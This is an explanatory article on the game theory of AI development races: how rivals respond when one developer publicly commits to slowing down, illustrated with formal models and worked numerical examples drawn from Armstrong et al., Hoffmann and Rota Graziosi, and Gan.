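# Committing to safety first in an AI race: how rivals respond to public and conditional commitments

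## What does it mean for an AI developer to commit to safety first?

An AI race is a competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in which finishing first brings a large advantage and caution slows a developer down. A developer that tests a model for longer, or holds it back until it is secure against theft, probably lowers the risk of a disaster, but its rivals can use the extra time to pull ahead. A developer commits to safety first when it makes a public, binding choice about how cautious to be before its rivals make theirs. The rivals may respond by becoming more cautious or by speeding up.

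Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, did something close to this in late 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first large stage of training) by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He thought six weeks was a lot to give up. In a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he estimated that American frontier companies are usually no more than a few months apart and lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most.

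### The race model of 2013

Formal work on such races usually starts from a short technical report by three researchers at Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wanted to know how much risk teams would run if each of them chose its precautions purely in its own interest. The journal *AI and Society* published *Racing to the precipice* in 2016. The rules of the model are these:

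- Each of n teams has a capability c. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety costs one unit of speed. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The precautions of the losing teams have no effect on this.
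- A safe winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. After a disaster everyone gets 0.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much ability counts compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, a team can overtake most competitors by cutting safety a little.

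If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level s. Suppose one team then reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

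With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of s = 1/2, which gives an even chance of disaster. Five teams settle at s = 1/5, which gives a four-in-five chance. Two teams with half as much enmity would choose complete safety. Safety falls because each team gains by cutting it while the others keep theirs unchanged. Once all the teams have made the same cut, none has a better chance of winning than before, and the winning AI is more dangerous.

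Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowing about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. Suppose every team knows every capability, and the top team has safety level s. The second team, a distance Δ behind, can win only by setting its safety Δ below s. Its expected payoff is then s − Δ, against (1 − e)s if it stays behind, so it gains by doing this whenever s is above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the top team can therefore sustain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 is two in three. The risk is the same when each team knows only its own capability, but falls to one in two when neither team knows any capability.

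The 2013 model is deliberately simple. It represents all hostility with one number and trades safety against speed at a fixed rate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for the model's central mechanism. In exploratory analyses, participants found unsafe development attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, even though they bore the risk themselves. This supports the model's account of competitive pressure, but it provides little evidence about how people treat a shared catastrophe, since a disaster in the model ruins everyone.

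### Choosing at once and choosing first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, all teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes it as a static game. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. A team in such a game cannot influence the others by being careful, because they learn of its care too late to react.

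In 1934, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed a different order of play, in which two firms sell the same product and one sets its output before the other. The second firm sees that output and chooses its own in response. The first firm therefore works out the response to each output it could set, and picks the one that leaves it best off. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) describes this strategy as "the best response to the best response". The outcome is called a leader-follower equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium.

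An example with invented payoffs shows how much the order of moves can matter. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the first mover (the developer that commits before the other chooses), and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First mover fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

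If both developers choose at the same time, the first mover does better by being fast whatever the rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival is fast. The rival can work this out, so it is fast too, and each gets 1. If the first mover instead commits to being careful before the rival chooses, the rival gets 3 by being careful and 2 by being fast, so it chooses to be careful and both get 3.

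The benefit disappears if the rival gets 4 instead of 2 from racing while its opponent is careful. The rival would then race, leaving a careful first mover with 0. Foreseeing this, the first mover would commit to racing or not commit at all. Von Stackelberg's idea therefore doesn't imply that the first mover will choose to be careful.

Zhang and her co-authors cite a general result that the first mover does at least as well as it would in any equilibrium where both sides move at once, because it could commit to whatever it would have chosen in that equilibrium. This assumes that a rival who is indifferent between two replies picks the one that is better for the first mover. The result applies only if the first mover chooses the commitment that maximizes its own payoff, so it does not guarantee this outcome for a company that commits to a high safety level out of conviction. It also covers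 only the first mover's payoff, which may rise along with the risk of disaster.

### What commitment adds to an announcement

A promise changes the game in this way only if the rival sees it before choosing and the first mover cannot gain by undoing it later.

The table shows why both are necessary. If the rival never hears of the promise, it still expects the first developer to choose speed, so it chooses speed too, and the careful developer gets 0. If the rival hears the promise but sees that the first developer can easily back out, it will disregard the promise, because once the rival has chosen care, the first developer can switch to speed and get 4 instead of 3. A developer can be sincere and still fail to commit in this sense, because the rival's choice depends on what it expects the developer to do later.

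By this standard, Anthropic's delay was publicly announced restraint with little commitment behind it. Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments and made no permanent promise, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see the new one. But its author believes the company did move something, and concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders therefore have reason to think the delay is real, but they cannot check when it ends, which Anthropic decides for itself.

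Law, contracts and outside inspection could make a promise harder to break, though perhaps not hard enough when the prize is largest. Bova and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, worry that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce its promise.

### Three promises that go by the same name

People use "commitment" for promises that work quite differently in a race. It helps to ask what the developer's safety level depends on.

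**An unconditional commitment** fixes a developer's safety level whatever its rivals do. In the notation of the 2013 model, a developer announces s = 0.8 and keeps to it even if its rivals drop to 0.2. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines roughly this type of promise, with one laboratory holding its research to a slower pace while its competitors choose their own.

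**A conditional commitment** ties a developer's safety level to what its rivals do, as in "we hold back if you do". Bova and colleagues study one example, the Windfall Clause, which is a pledge to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. In their design, the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company gives up anything by signing before the others. Fudan University describes a similar proposal for a pause, in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop AI development together, subject to verification.

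An **if-then commitment** requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place before going further if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The condition concerns the developer's own technology, not its rivals' conduct, so its test results may lead it to slow down while everyone else races, or the reverse.

The if-then form is common in the industry. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, observed that companies' if-then commitments were often rather vague and explicitly marked as early or exploratory. He defended this because he thought AI risk management was immature and companies would learn faster by trying out rough policies and revising them than by waiting for rigorous ones. That is a good argument about learning, but a rival has little reason to rely on a policy that its author expects to rewrite, and in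 the theory of commitment, a commitment works only if the rival relies on it.

Real documents also mix these forms. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The framework bases safeguards on what OpenAI's models can do, and the added clause lets OpenAI lower them in response to a rival's behaviour.

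### First mover and front-runner

The word "leader" is confusing here because papers use it in two ways. Zhang and colleagues use it for whoever acts first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use it for the firm whose technology is ahead, and "follower" for the firm behind. These can be different companies, since a firm that is behind may commit before anyone else does. For instance, Rodriguez recounts that earlier in 2026, before Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. That order does not tell us which of the two companies had the better technology. How much a firm gives up by committing, and how a rival responds, may well depend on which of them is ahead, so it helps to use "first mover" for the firm that acts first and "front-runner" for the firm with the better technology.

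Few papers on AI races include a first mover, and most assume that rivals choose simultaneously. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, two companies race over many rounds. A safe choice advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices carry a growing risk of a setback. Both companies "commit" to a choice in every round, but here that means neither can see the other's choice until both have chosen, which is nearly the opposite of a public commitment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each race or pause, and looks for combinations of choices that neither state would change on its own.

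Papers that use the term "Stackelberg" often study something other than one AI developer committing before another. Zhang and colleagues use the leader-follower game to model a regulator and the AI companies, with either side moving first. Their definitions also fit two competing developers, but their conclusions about regulation do not establish how one company responds to another. Fudenberg and Koh study rival firms that watch and react to each other and can change speed at any time, but neither firm can commit itself at the start. Gan's restrained laboratory is closer to a developer that commits first.

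### Matched caution or a lost lead

Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with two possibilities. If one firm slows down, its rival may press ahead. Or the rivalry may lead both firms to hold back, because both want to avoid the same bad outcome. Fudenberg and Koh trace this second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

Anthropic's strategy relies on a version of the hopeful outcome, which it calls a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of how this works in hiring. Recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Customers or the press sometimes have a similar effect. This is Amodei's testimony about his own company, and the 2013 model doesn't include the mechanism, since its teams compete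 only to finish first. The mechanism would make caution partly an advantage in competing for staff and customers. It is much less clear that it works for a practice as demanding as a long delay than for an easy one.

In the pessimistic case Rodriguez presents, no company wants to be the first to slow down, even if all of them would prefer a slower race, because every week that one holds back, a competitor can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Losing the lead may also limit how much a developer can improve safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so a careful developer that loses the race makes the world safer only to the extent that it changes the winner's choices.

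## When do rivals answer restraint with restraint, and when with speed?

When a developer commits to caution, a rival can respond with a matching reply, becoming more cautious too, or an offsetting reply, becoming less cautious and undoing part of the developer's restraint. The rival in the two-by-two example above matched only because the assumed payoffs led it to. It is harder to work out when a real race would have such payoffs.

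Economists first studied this for firms that compete on price or output. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the standard terms, "strategic complements" for matching and "strategic substitutes" for offsetting. Actions are complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises what a competitor gains from being slightly more aggressive itself, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. Firms usually match price cuts, since a cut by one shop gives the shop next door a reason to cut too. They usually offset changes in output, because a firm that expands leaves less of the market for others.

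In an AI race, the equivalent test is how much the rival gains from going slightly faster after the first mover has slowed down.

### What a first mover gains by committing

The models in this section measure caution by speed, with a lower speed meaning more safety. Suppose all developers are in the simultaneous equilibrium, where each has chosen its best speed given the others' speeds, and one of them considers committing to go slightly slower.

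A small change from the first mover's best speed barely reduces its payoff directly, because the payoff curve is flat there, like the top of a hill. The effect is larger if its rivals respond by changing their own speeds. A slower rival always helps the first mover by reducing the risk of disaster and improving its chance of winning, while a faster rival always hurts it.

In calculus terms, the change in the first mover's payoff per unit of its own speed is

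direct effect + (effect of the rival's speed on the first mover) × (slope of the rival's reply).

At the simultaneous equilibrium, a small change in the first mover's speed has no direct effect on its own payoff, but a faster rival lowers that payoff. The first mover therefore gains by committing to whichever change in speed makes the rival slow down. If the rival matches changes in speed, so that its reply has a positive slope, the first mover should commit to less speed. If the rival offsets them, the slope is negative and the first mover should commit to more.

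Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, studied a broad class of two-player contests in which effort raises a player's chance of winning but shrinks the prize for both. An AI race is similar because speed improves a developer's chance of winning but makes it less likely that there will be anything to win. The paper proves that the first mover exerts less effort than in simultaneous play if and only if the other player would answer restraint with restraint. The follower exerts less effort than in simultaneous play in either case, so a self-interested first mover always slows its rival, but it may do so by going faster itself.

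Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, named the strategies that follow from this. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* illustrates them with a firm deciding whether to enter a market against Sony. A "fat cat" enters with a small capacity so that Sony won't feel threatened. This commits the firm to being soft, which makes Sony soft too. A "top dog" enters on a large scale so that Sony will stay out. The "lean and hungry look" means not committing, and it suits a firm whose commitment would make it soft and its rivals tough.

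An AI developer that promises caution in the hope that others will follow is attempting a "fat cat" strategy. If its rivals would instead speed up when it slows down and slow down when it speeds up, a purely self-interested developer should not make that promise. It would do better to commit to speed, which is the "top dog" strategy.

### A race for a prize under a shared hazard

A simple model shows when each kind of reply occurs. There are N developers, and each picks a speed x. Their speeds add up to a total X, and the chance that no disaster occurs is exp(−X). This is 61 percent when X is 0.5 and 37 percent when X is 1. A developer's chance of winning, p, is its own share of the total speed, x/X. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize P, and every developer keeps a stake K whether it wins or loses. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Each developer's payoff is therefore

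exp(−X) × (P × x/X + K).

An earlier paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), uses a similar model. It also makes a developer's chance of winning equal to its share of the total, but measures performance rather than speed. In the main version, each developer adds its own independent risk of a disaster that harms all of them. A disaster subtracts an amount from each developer's payoff, which affects its choices in the same way as losing a stake of that size. But developers in this model also pay for computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They all choose at once, so the paper does not cover a developer that commits first.

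Suppose a developer adds a small amount of speed, d, while the others keep theirs unchanged. Its chance of winning rises by d × p(1 − p)/x. The risk of disaster rises too, which costs the developer a fraction d of what it expects to have if all goes well, K + P × p. It stops adding speed when the gain equals the cost:

P × p(1 − p)/x = K + P × p.

When all N developers are alike, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and the equation gives a total speed of X = (N − 1)P/(NK + P). A bigger prize P makes the race faster, and a bigger stake K makes it slower.

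### Two effects of a rival's restraint

If one developer slows down a little, each of the others becomes more likely to win without changing its own speed. This affects both sides of the equation.

The right-hand side rises because a developer that is more likely to win has more to lose in a disaster, which gives it a reason to slow down. The proportional increase is NP/(NK + P) per unit of p.

The left-hand side depends on p(1 − p), where p is the developer's chance of winning. It is largest when p is one half, because extra speed does most to change the result when the race is evenly balanced. A developer with two or more equal rivals has less than an even chance, so when one of them slows down, its odds move closer to even. Extra speed then improves its chance of winning by more than before, which gives it a reason to speed up. In proportional terms, the left-hand side rises at a rate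 of N(N − 2)/(N − 1) per unit of p.

The developer slows down if the cost side rises by more than the gain side. Setting the first expression above the second and simplifying leaves a short condition:

P/K > N(N − 2).

Rivals respond to a small act of restraint with restraint of their own only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake. If the prize is smaller, they offset the restraint by speeding up. Rivals also respond to one another, which changes the size of the response but not its direction.

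With two developers the threshold is zero, so a rival always matches restraint. Each developer starts with an even chance of winning, where p(1 − p) peaks and hardly changes, so the only remaining effect is that the rival has more to lose. The threshold rises quickly with the number of developers. The table also gives the threshold as enmity, e, from the 2013 race model, whose payoffs amount to a prize of e and a stake of 1 − e.

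| Number of equal developers | Rivals match if the prize exceeds | Equivalent level of enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (always) | 0 |
| 3 | 3 times the stake | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 times the stake | 0.89 |
| 5 | 15 times the stake | 0.94 |
| 6 | 24 times the stake | 0.96 |

Rivals are more likely to match a competitor's restraint when they care more about winning. When a competitor slows down, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose. A large stake also makes developers cautious, but equally so whether they are likely to win or not. In a race with a large stake and a modest prize, a competitor's restraint therefore adds little to what each rival could lose, while making the race noticeably easier to win.

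In this model, the cases where rivals match restraint are also very dangerous when there are three or more developers. At the threshold, total speed equals N − 2, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster with three developers and 86 percent with four. These probabilities depend on how strongly speed decides the winner. If a speed advantage counted for less, everyone would go slower and the race would be safer, but the threshold would stay the same.

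Gan reaches the same condition, N(N − 2), using a different contest, in which the odds of winning depend on how many months earlier one laboratory arrives than another, not on the ratio of their speeds. The two models agree because each gives a developer a chance of winning, p, equal to its own score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. A little extra speed therefore raises that chance in proportion to p(1 − p), however the model turns speed into a score. In both models, the hazards of different developers also add up, so one developer's speed does not change how much danger another's extra speed creates.

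The condition is therefore fairly robust to the details of the contest, but applying it requires knowing the prize and the stake. Gan's baseline, with three laboratories and a prize three times the stake, is exactly on the threshold. Rivals in it do not respond to a slight slowdown by one laboratory, but they do slow down in response to a large one. The simple model behaves the same way. With three developers, a prize of 3 and a stake of 1, all start at a speed of 0.333. If one nearly stops, the other two slow to about 0.3.

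Rivals answer restraint with restraint only because they share the hazard. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi contrast their results with a 1987 analysis by the economist Avinash Dixit, in which two contestants compete for a prize of fixed value and each bears the cost of its own effort. If the two are equally strong, neither has reason to commit to a slightly different effort, because the other would not respond. In an AI race, speed also creates a risk that everyone shares, and a developer that becomes more likely to win has more to lose from its own speed as well as from its rival's.

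### Two developers: the first mover gains by slowing down

An example shows how large these effects can be. The numbers here and in the next example are illustrations, not estimates for real companies. Two developers compete for a prize of 2, with a stake of 1. If they choose at the same time, each picks a speed of 0.25. They have a 61 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 1.213.

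Suppose one developer commits to 0.24 instead. If its rival stayed at 0.25, the first mover would lose about 0.0003. But the rival's best reply is to slow to about 0.248, which is worth about 0.005 to the first mover, sixteen times that loss. Further reductions bring smaller gains, and eventually losses, as the table shows.

| First mover's speed | Rival's reply | Chance of no disaster | First mover's chance of winning | First mover's payoff | Rival's payoff |
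|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 61% | 50% | 1.213 | 1.213 |
| 0.20 | 0.238 | 65% | 46% | 1.235 | 1.347 |
| 0.116 | 0.203 | 73% | 36% | 1.254 | 1.654 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 82% | 25% | 1.228 | 2.047 |

The first mover does best at a speed of about 0.116, less than half its original speed. The rival slows by about a fifth, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 61 to 73 percent. The first mover's payoff rises by only 3 percent, while the rival's rises by 36 percent.

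The first mover gains even though its chance of winning falls from 50 to 36 percent. The rival slows down because it is now more likely to win and therefore has more to lose. It would not have had this reason to be careful if the first mover's chance of winning had stayed the same.

A developer that cares about safety for its own sake can slow down further. Any speed between about 0.04 and 0.25 leaves it better off than in the simultaneous equilibrium, so it could cut its speed by four fifths, to 0.05, and still gain. The figures for such deep cuts are less reliable, because the chance of winning depends on the ratio of speeds, which lets a rival facing an almost stationary opponent win while barely moving, and because the model leaves out customers and investors who could punish a developer for being slow.

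As in the two-by-two example, this works only if the promise binds. Once the rival has settled at 0.203, the first mover could raise its payoff from 1.254 to about 1.34 by speeding up again to about 0.239.

### Three developers: restraint costs the first mover

With three developers, a prize of 1 and a stake of 1, the prize is well below the threshold of three times the stake, so small changes in one developer's speed lead to offsetting replies from the others. When all three choose at once, each picks a speed of 0.167 in equilibrium. The chance of avoiding disaster is again 61 percent, and each developer expects a payoff of 0.809.

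| First mover's speed | Each rival's reply | Chance of no disaster | First mover's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.167 | 61% | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| 0.08 | 0.172 | 66% | 0.779 | 0.921 |
| 0.326 | 0.146 | 54% | 0.824 | 0.666 |

If one developer commits to a speed of 0.08, each of the other two raises its speed to about 0.172. Together, they undo only about 11 percent of the reduction, so the race as a whole still becomes safer. But the restrained developer's payoff falls to 0.779, while each of its rivals gets 0.921.

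If a developer wanted only to maximize its own payoff and could make a binding commitment first, it would instead commit to a speed of about 0.326, nearly twice what it would choose in a simultaneous race. Its rivals would then slow down to 0.146, because they would now be unlikely to win and extra speed would help them little. The first mover's payoff would rise slightly, to 0.824, but each rival's would fall to 0.666, and the chance of avoiding disaster would drop from 61 to 54 percent.

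Restraint can therefore be useful even when rivals offset some of it. In this example, a developer that slows down out of conviction still reduces the total risk, but it lowers its own payoff by about 4 percent, so self-interest gives it no reason to slow down. It would have to value the safer outcome for more than its own share of the prize and the stake.

Rivals can also reverse their response when the restraint is large. As the first mover slows down further, its rivals speed up until its speed falls to about 0.07. If it slows more than that, they slow down too, and if it almost stops, they return to their starting speed of 0.167. The condition P/K > N(N − 2) describes only the response to a small change among developers that start out equal.

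All of this assumes that rivals calculate their best reply. There is little evidence on whether people do, but some of it suggests that they match their opponent's behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the strongest behavioural predictor of whether a participant chose unsafe development was the opponent's previous choice. The paper suggests credible commitments to safe development as one way to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. However, participants chose repeatedly, so they may have been retaliating or reciprocating rather than working out what served them best. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rivals copy each other's caution and recklessness, but it does not test how someone responds to a single binding promise.

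### Why a developer may prefer to follow

In the two-developer example, the first mover gained 0.041 by committing and its rival gained 0.441, nearly eleven times as much. The economist Esther Gal-Or made the general point in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) that the player who moves second can do better than the one who moves first when each player's best reply is to move in the same direction as the other.

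When one competitor holds back, a similar rival can gain by holding back too, but by less. If one of two similar firms commits to a higher price, the other raises its price by a smaller amount. Both earn more per sale, and the second firm also takes customers from the first. In the AI race, a rival that slows down by less than the first mover gets the same reduction in risk and a better chance of winning. Moving second is not always better when competitors are unequal. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (Amir and Stepanova) shows that a firm with a large enough cost advantage does better by setting its price first.

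*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that, when one of two equal competitors moves first, under fairly mild conditions the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both moved at once. The theorem does not cover the three-developer example, but that example fits the same pattern, since the rivals of a first mover that commits to speed end up well below their original payoff.

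Developers may be able to choose whether to commit early or wait. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi model this choice by adding a stage to their contest in which each player announces whether it will move early or late. If both pick the same time, they move simultaneously. If each player would offset the other's move, both choose to move early, so neither leads. If each would match the other's move, one leads and the other follows, and both do better than if they had moved simultaneously. Either player could be the leader, however, and they may disagree about who should be.

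In one of their examples, two players each divide 10 units of a resource between producing a shared prize and fighting over it. Fighting takes twice as much out of production for player 1 as for player 2.

| Who moves first | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.95 | 3.08 |
| Player 1 | 2.00 | 3.81 |
| Player 2 | 2.40 | 3.13 |

Each player is better off leading than having no leader, and best off if the other leads. To determine which player leads, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi use a standard criterion that compares how much the players would lose by failing to coordinate. By this criterion, player 1 leads here. When the players are identical, the criterion does not determine a leader.

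The two equal developers in the race have this problem. Suppose neither knows what the other will do, and each commits early with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and waiting. That probability is only about 9 percent, because a developer does so much better by following than by leading. Exactly one developer then commits early about 16 percent of the time. In the remaining 84 percent of cases, they return to the simultaneous equilibrium, usually because both waited for the other to go first.

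## How much risk does one developer's restraint remove?

The examples above give speed no unit, so they can't be used to estimate how much danger a real slowdown would remove. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models the same kind of race in calendar time. Three equal developers pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work behind AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan then slows one developer and works out how the other two respond.

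### A race measured in months

Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent. A developer chooses only the share for capability research, keeps it constant for the whole period, and gives the rest to customers. With a capability share of 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25 percent adds only about four months, because research speed depends on the square root of the computing power used, and every developer's total computing power doubles every six months regardless.

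Using a capable model creates some danger every month, and training a more capable one also creates danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. If all three developers spend 50 percent on capability research, the probability of a catastrophe is 75 percent. A catastrophe at any of them leaves all three with nothing.

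If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a stake of 1 and one of them wins a prize of 3. Finishing first improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. Developers discount later payoffs by 0.25 percent a month.

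### What a month of delay is worth

An extra month gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also means another month of exposure to dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in danger the value of a month. To define it, let H be the total hazard over the takeoff period, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). If all developers spend slightly more on capability research, H rises and they finish sooner. The value of a month is

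V = (increase in H) / (months saved).

At 50 percent research, a month of delay would lower H by roughly 0.083, from a starting level of 1.39. The extra knowledge would lower it by about 0.108, and the extra exposure would raise it by about 0.026. The net reduction shrinks as developers slow down, because they have already removed much of the danger.

Developers accept another month of delay as long as its value exceeds what they lose by waiting, which Gan calls the hurdle. Under a common rule, all three finish together and one of them wins the prize whatever the pace, so the hurdle is only the monthly discount of 0.25 percent. The best common rule therefore slows research until the value of another month falls to 0.25 percent. That happens at a research share of 0.06 percent, where the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent.

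A developer choosing for itself has a hurdle of 8.3 percent, 33 times as high, partly because it is competing for the prize. When three developers are level, a month's head start raises one developer's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 when the prize is 3. Each developer expects to have 2 if all goes well (its stake plus a third of the prize), so the month is worth 2.5 percent of what it expects to have. Adding the discount brings this to 2.75 percent.

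The rest of the difference comes from the danger to others. A developer that speeds up puts all three payoffs at risk but counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

Neither reason alone would produce such a fast race. If speed had no effect on who wins the prize, developers would spend 0.33 percent on capability research and the risk would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but counted all the danger their own research creates, they would spend 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent.

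However, the 8.3 percent largely reflects Gan's assumption that racing developers spend 50 percent. Gan then chose how much a head start improves their odds so that 50 percent would be their equilibrium. The calculation does show that discounting and disregard for others' losses make up only 0.75 percentage points of the hurdle. If developers do race that fast, something like the prize has to explain the rest.

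### One developer slows down

Now suppose one developer, the first mover, fixes its research share at a lower level. The other two then settle on shares that are best replies to the first mover's share and to each other's.

| First mover's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if only the first mover slows | Risk if a common rule sets the same share for all | Part of the common rule's gain |
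|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A first mover that almost stops its research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. That is a lot for one company, but the same restraint by every company would lower the risk by 69 points.

Most of the 18 points come from the first mover's own slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formula for total hazard would give a risk of about 61 percent. The rivals' response removes only about four more points.

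The rivals slow down so little because they are still racing each other. With the first mover almost out of contention, each rival has nearly an even chance of winning instead of one in three. That gives each more to lose, but lowers its hurdle only from 8.3 to about 7.6 percent.

Rivals react even less to smaller cuts, because the prize Gan assumes puts the baseline exactly on the N(N − 2) threshold.

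### What the first mover pays

Gan reports how restraint changes the risk but not how much payoff a developer gives up by holding back, so the figures in this table are calculated from the published formulas and rounded results. A developer's payoff is the sum of its stake and its expected share of the prize, multiplied by the probability of no catastrophe and by the discount for its finishing date.

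| First mover's research share | First mover's chance of the prize | First mover's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.06% | 1% | 0.38 | 1.01 |

At 0.06 percent, the first mover finishes in month 69 and its rivals in month 20. Its chance of the prize drops to about 1 percent, which lowers its expected payoff if there is no catastrophe from 2 to 1.04. Finishing later reduces that payoff by another 12 percent. But the probability of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 43 percent, which multiplies every developer's payoff by 1.72. The first mover still ends up about 21 percent worse off, while each rival gets a little more than twice its original payoff.

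Being slow lowers a developer's payoff only because the others are fast. If a common rule held all three developers to 0.06 percent, each would receive a payoff of about 1.58, more than three times what it gets in the race.

Moderate cuts seem to reduce the first mover's payoff surprisingly little. Cutting to 10 percent reduces the payoff by 1 to 2 percent and lowers the risk by seven points. Cutting to 5 percent reduces the payoff by 3 to 4 percent and lowers the risk by ten points. Going further, to 0.06 percent, lowers the risk by only eight more points but reduces the payoff several times as much. A purely self-interested developer would choose none of the three cuts, but one that cares about safety somewhat more than its own interest requires might accept a large cut, though not a near-stop.

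A real company would probably lose more than this. Even at a 10 percent share, the first mover finishes almost ten months after its rivals, and Gan's payoffs leave out everything that happens in the meantime. A company that had visibly fallen behind might lose investors and staff, and with them the computing power that it keeps in the model.

### How far to trust the numbers

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for having checked the output. The numerical tests confirm that the reported outcomes are equilibria but do not rule out other equilibria.

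The figures of three companies, 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The group gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

The same example provides the number that makes delay worthwhile. The AI Futures Project guessed that risk could fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead applies that 40 percent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and infers from it how quickly safety knowledge grows. I think this is the most important assumption in the model, because without safety learning the value of a month is negative at every research share. Slowing down would then only prolong the exposure, even under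 a common rule.

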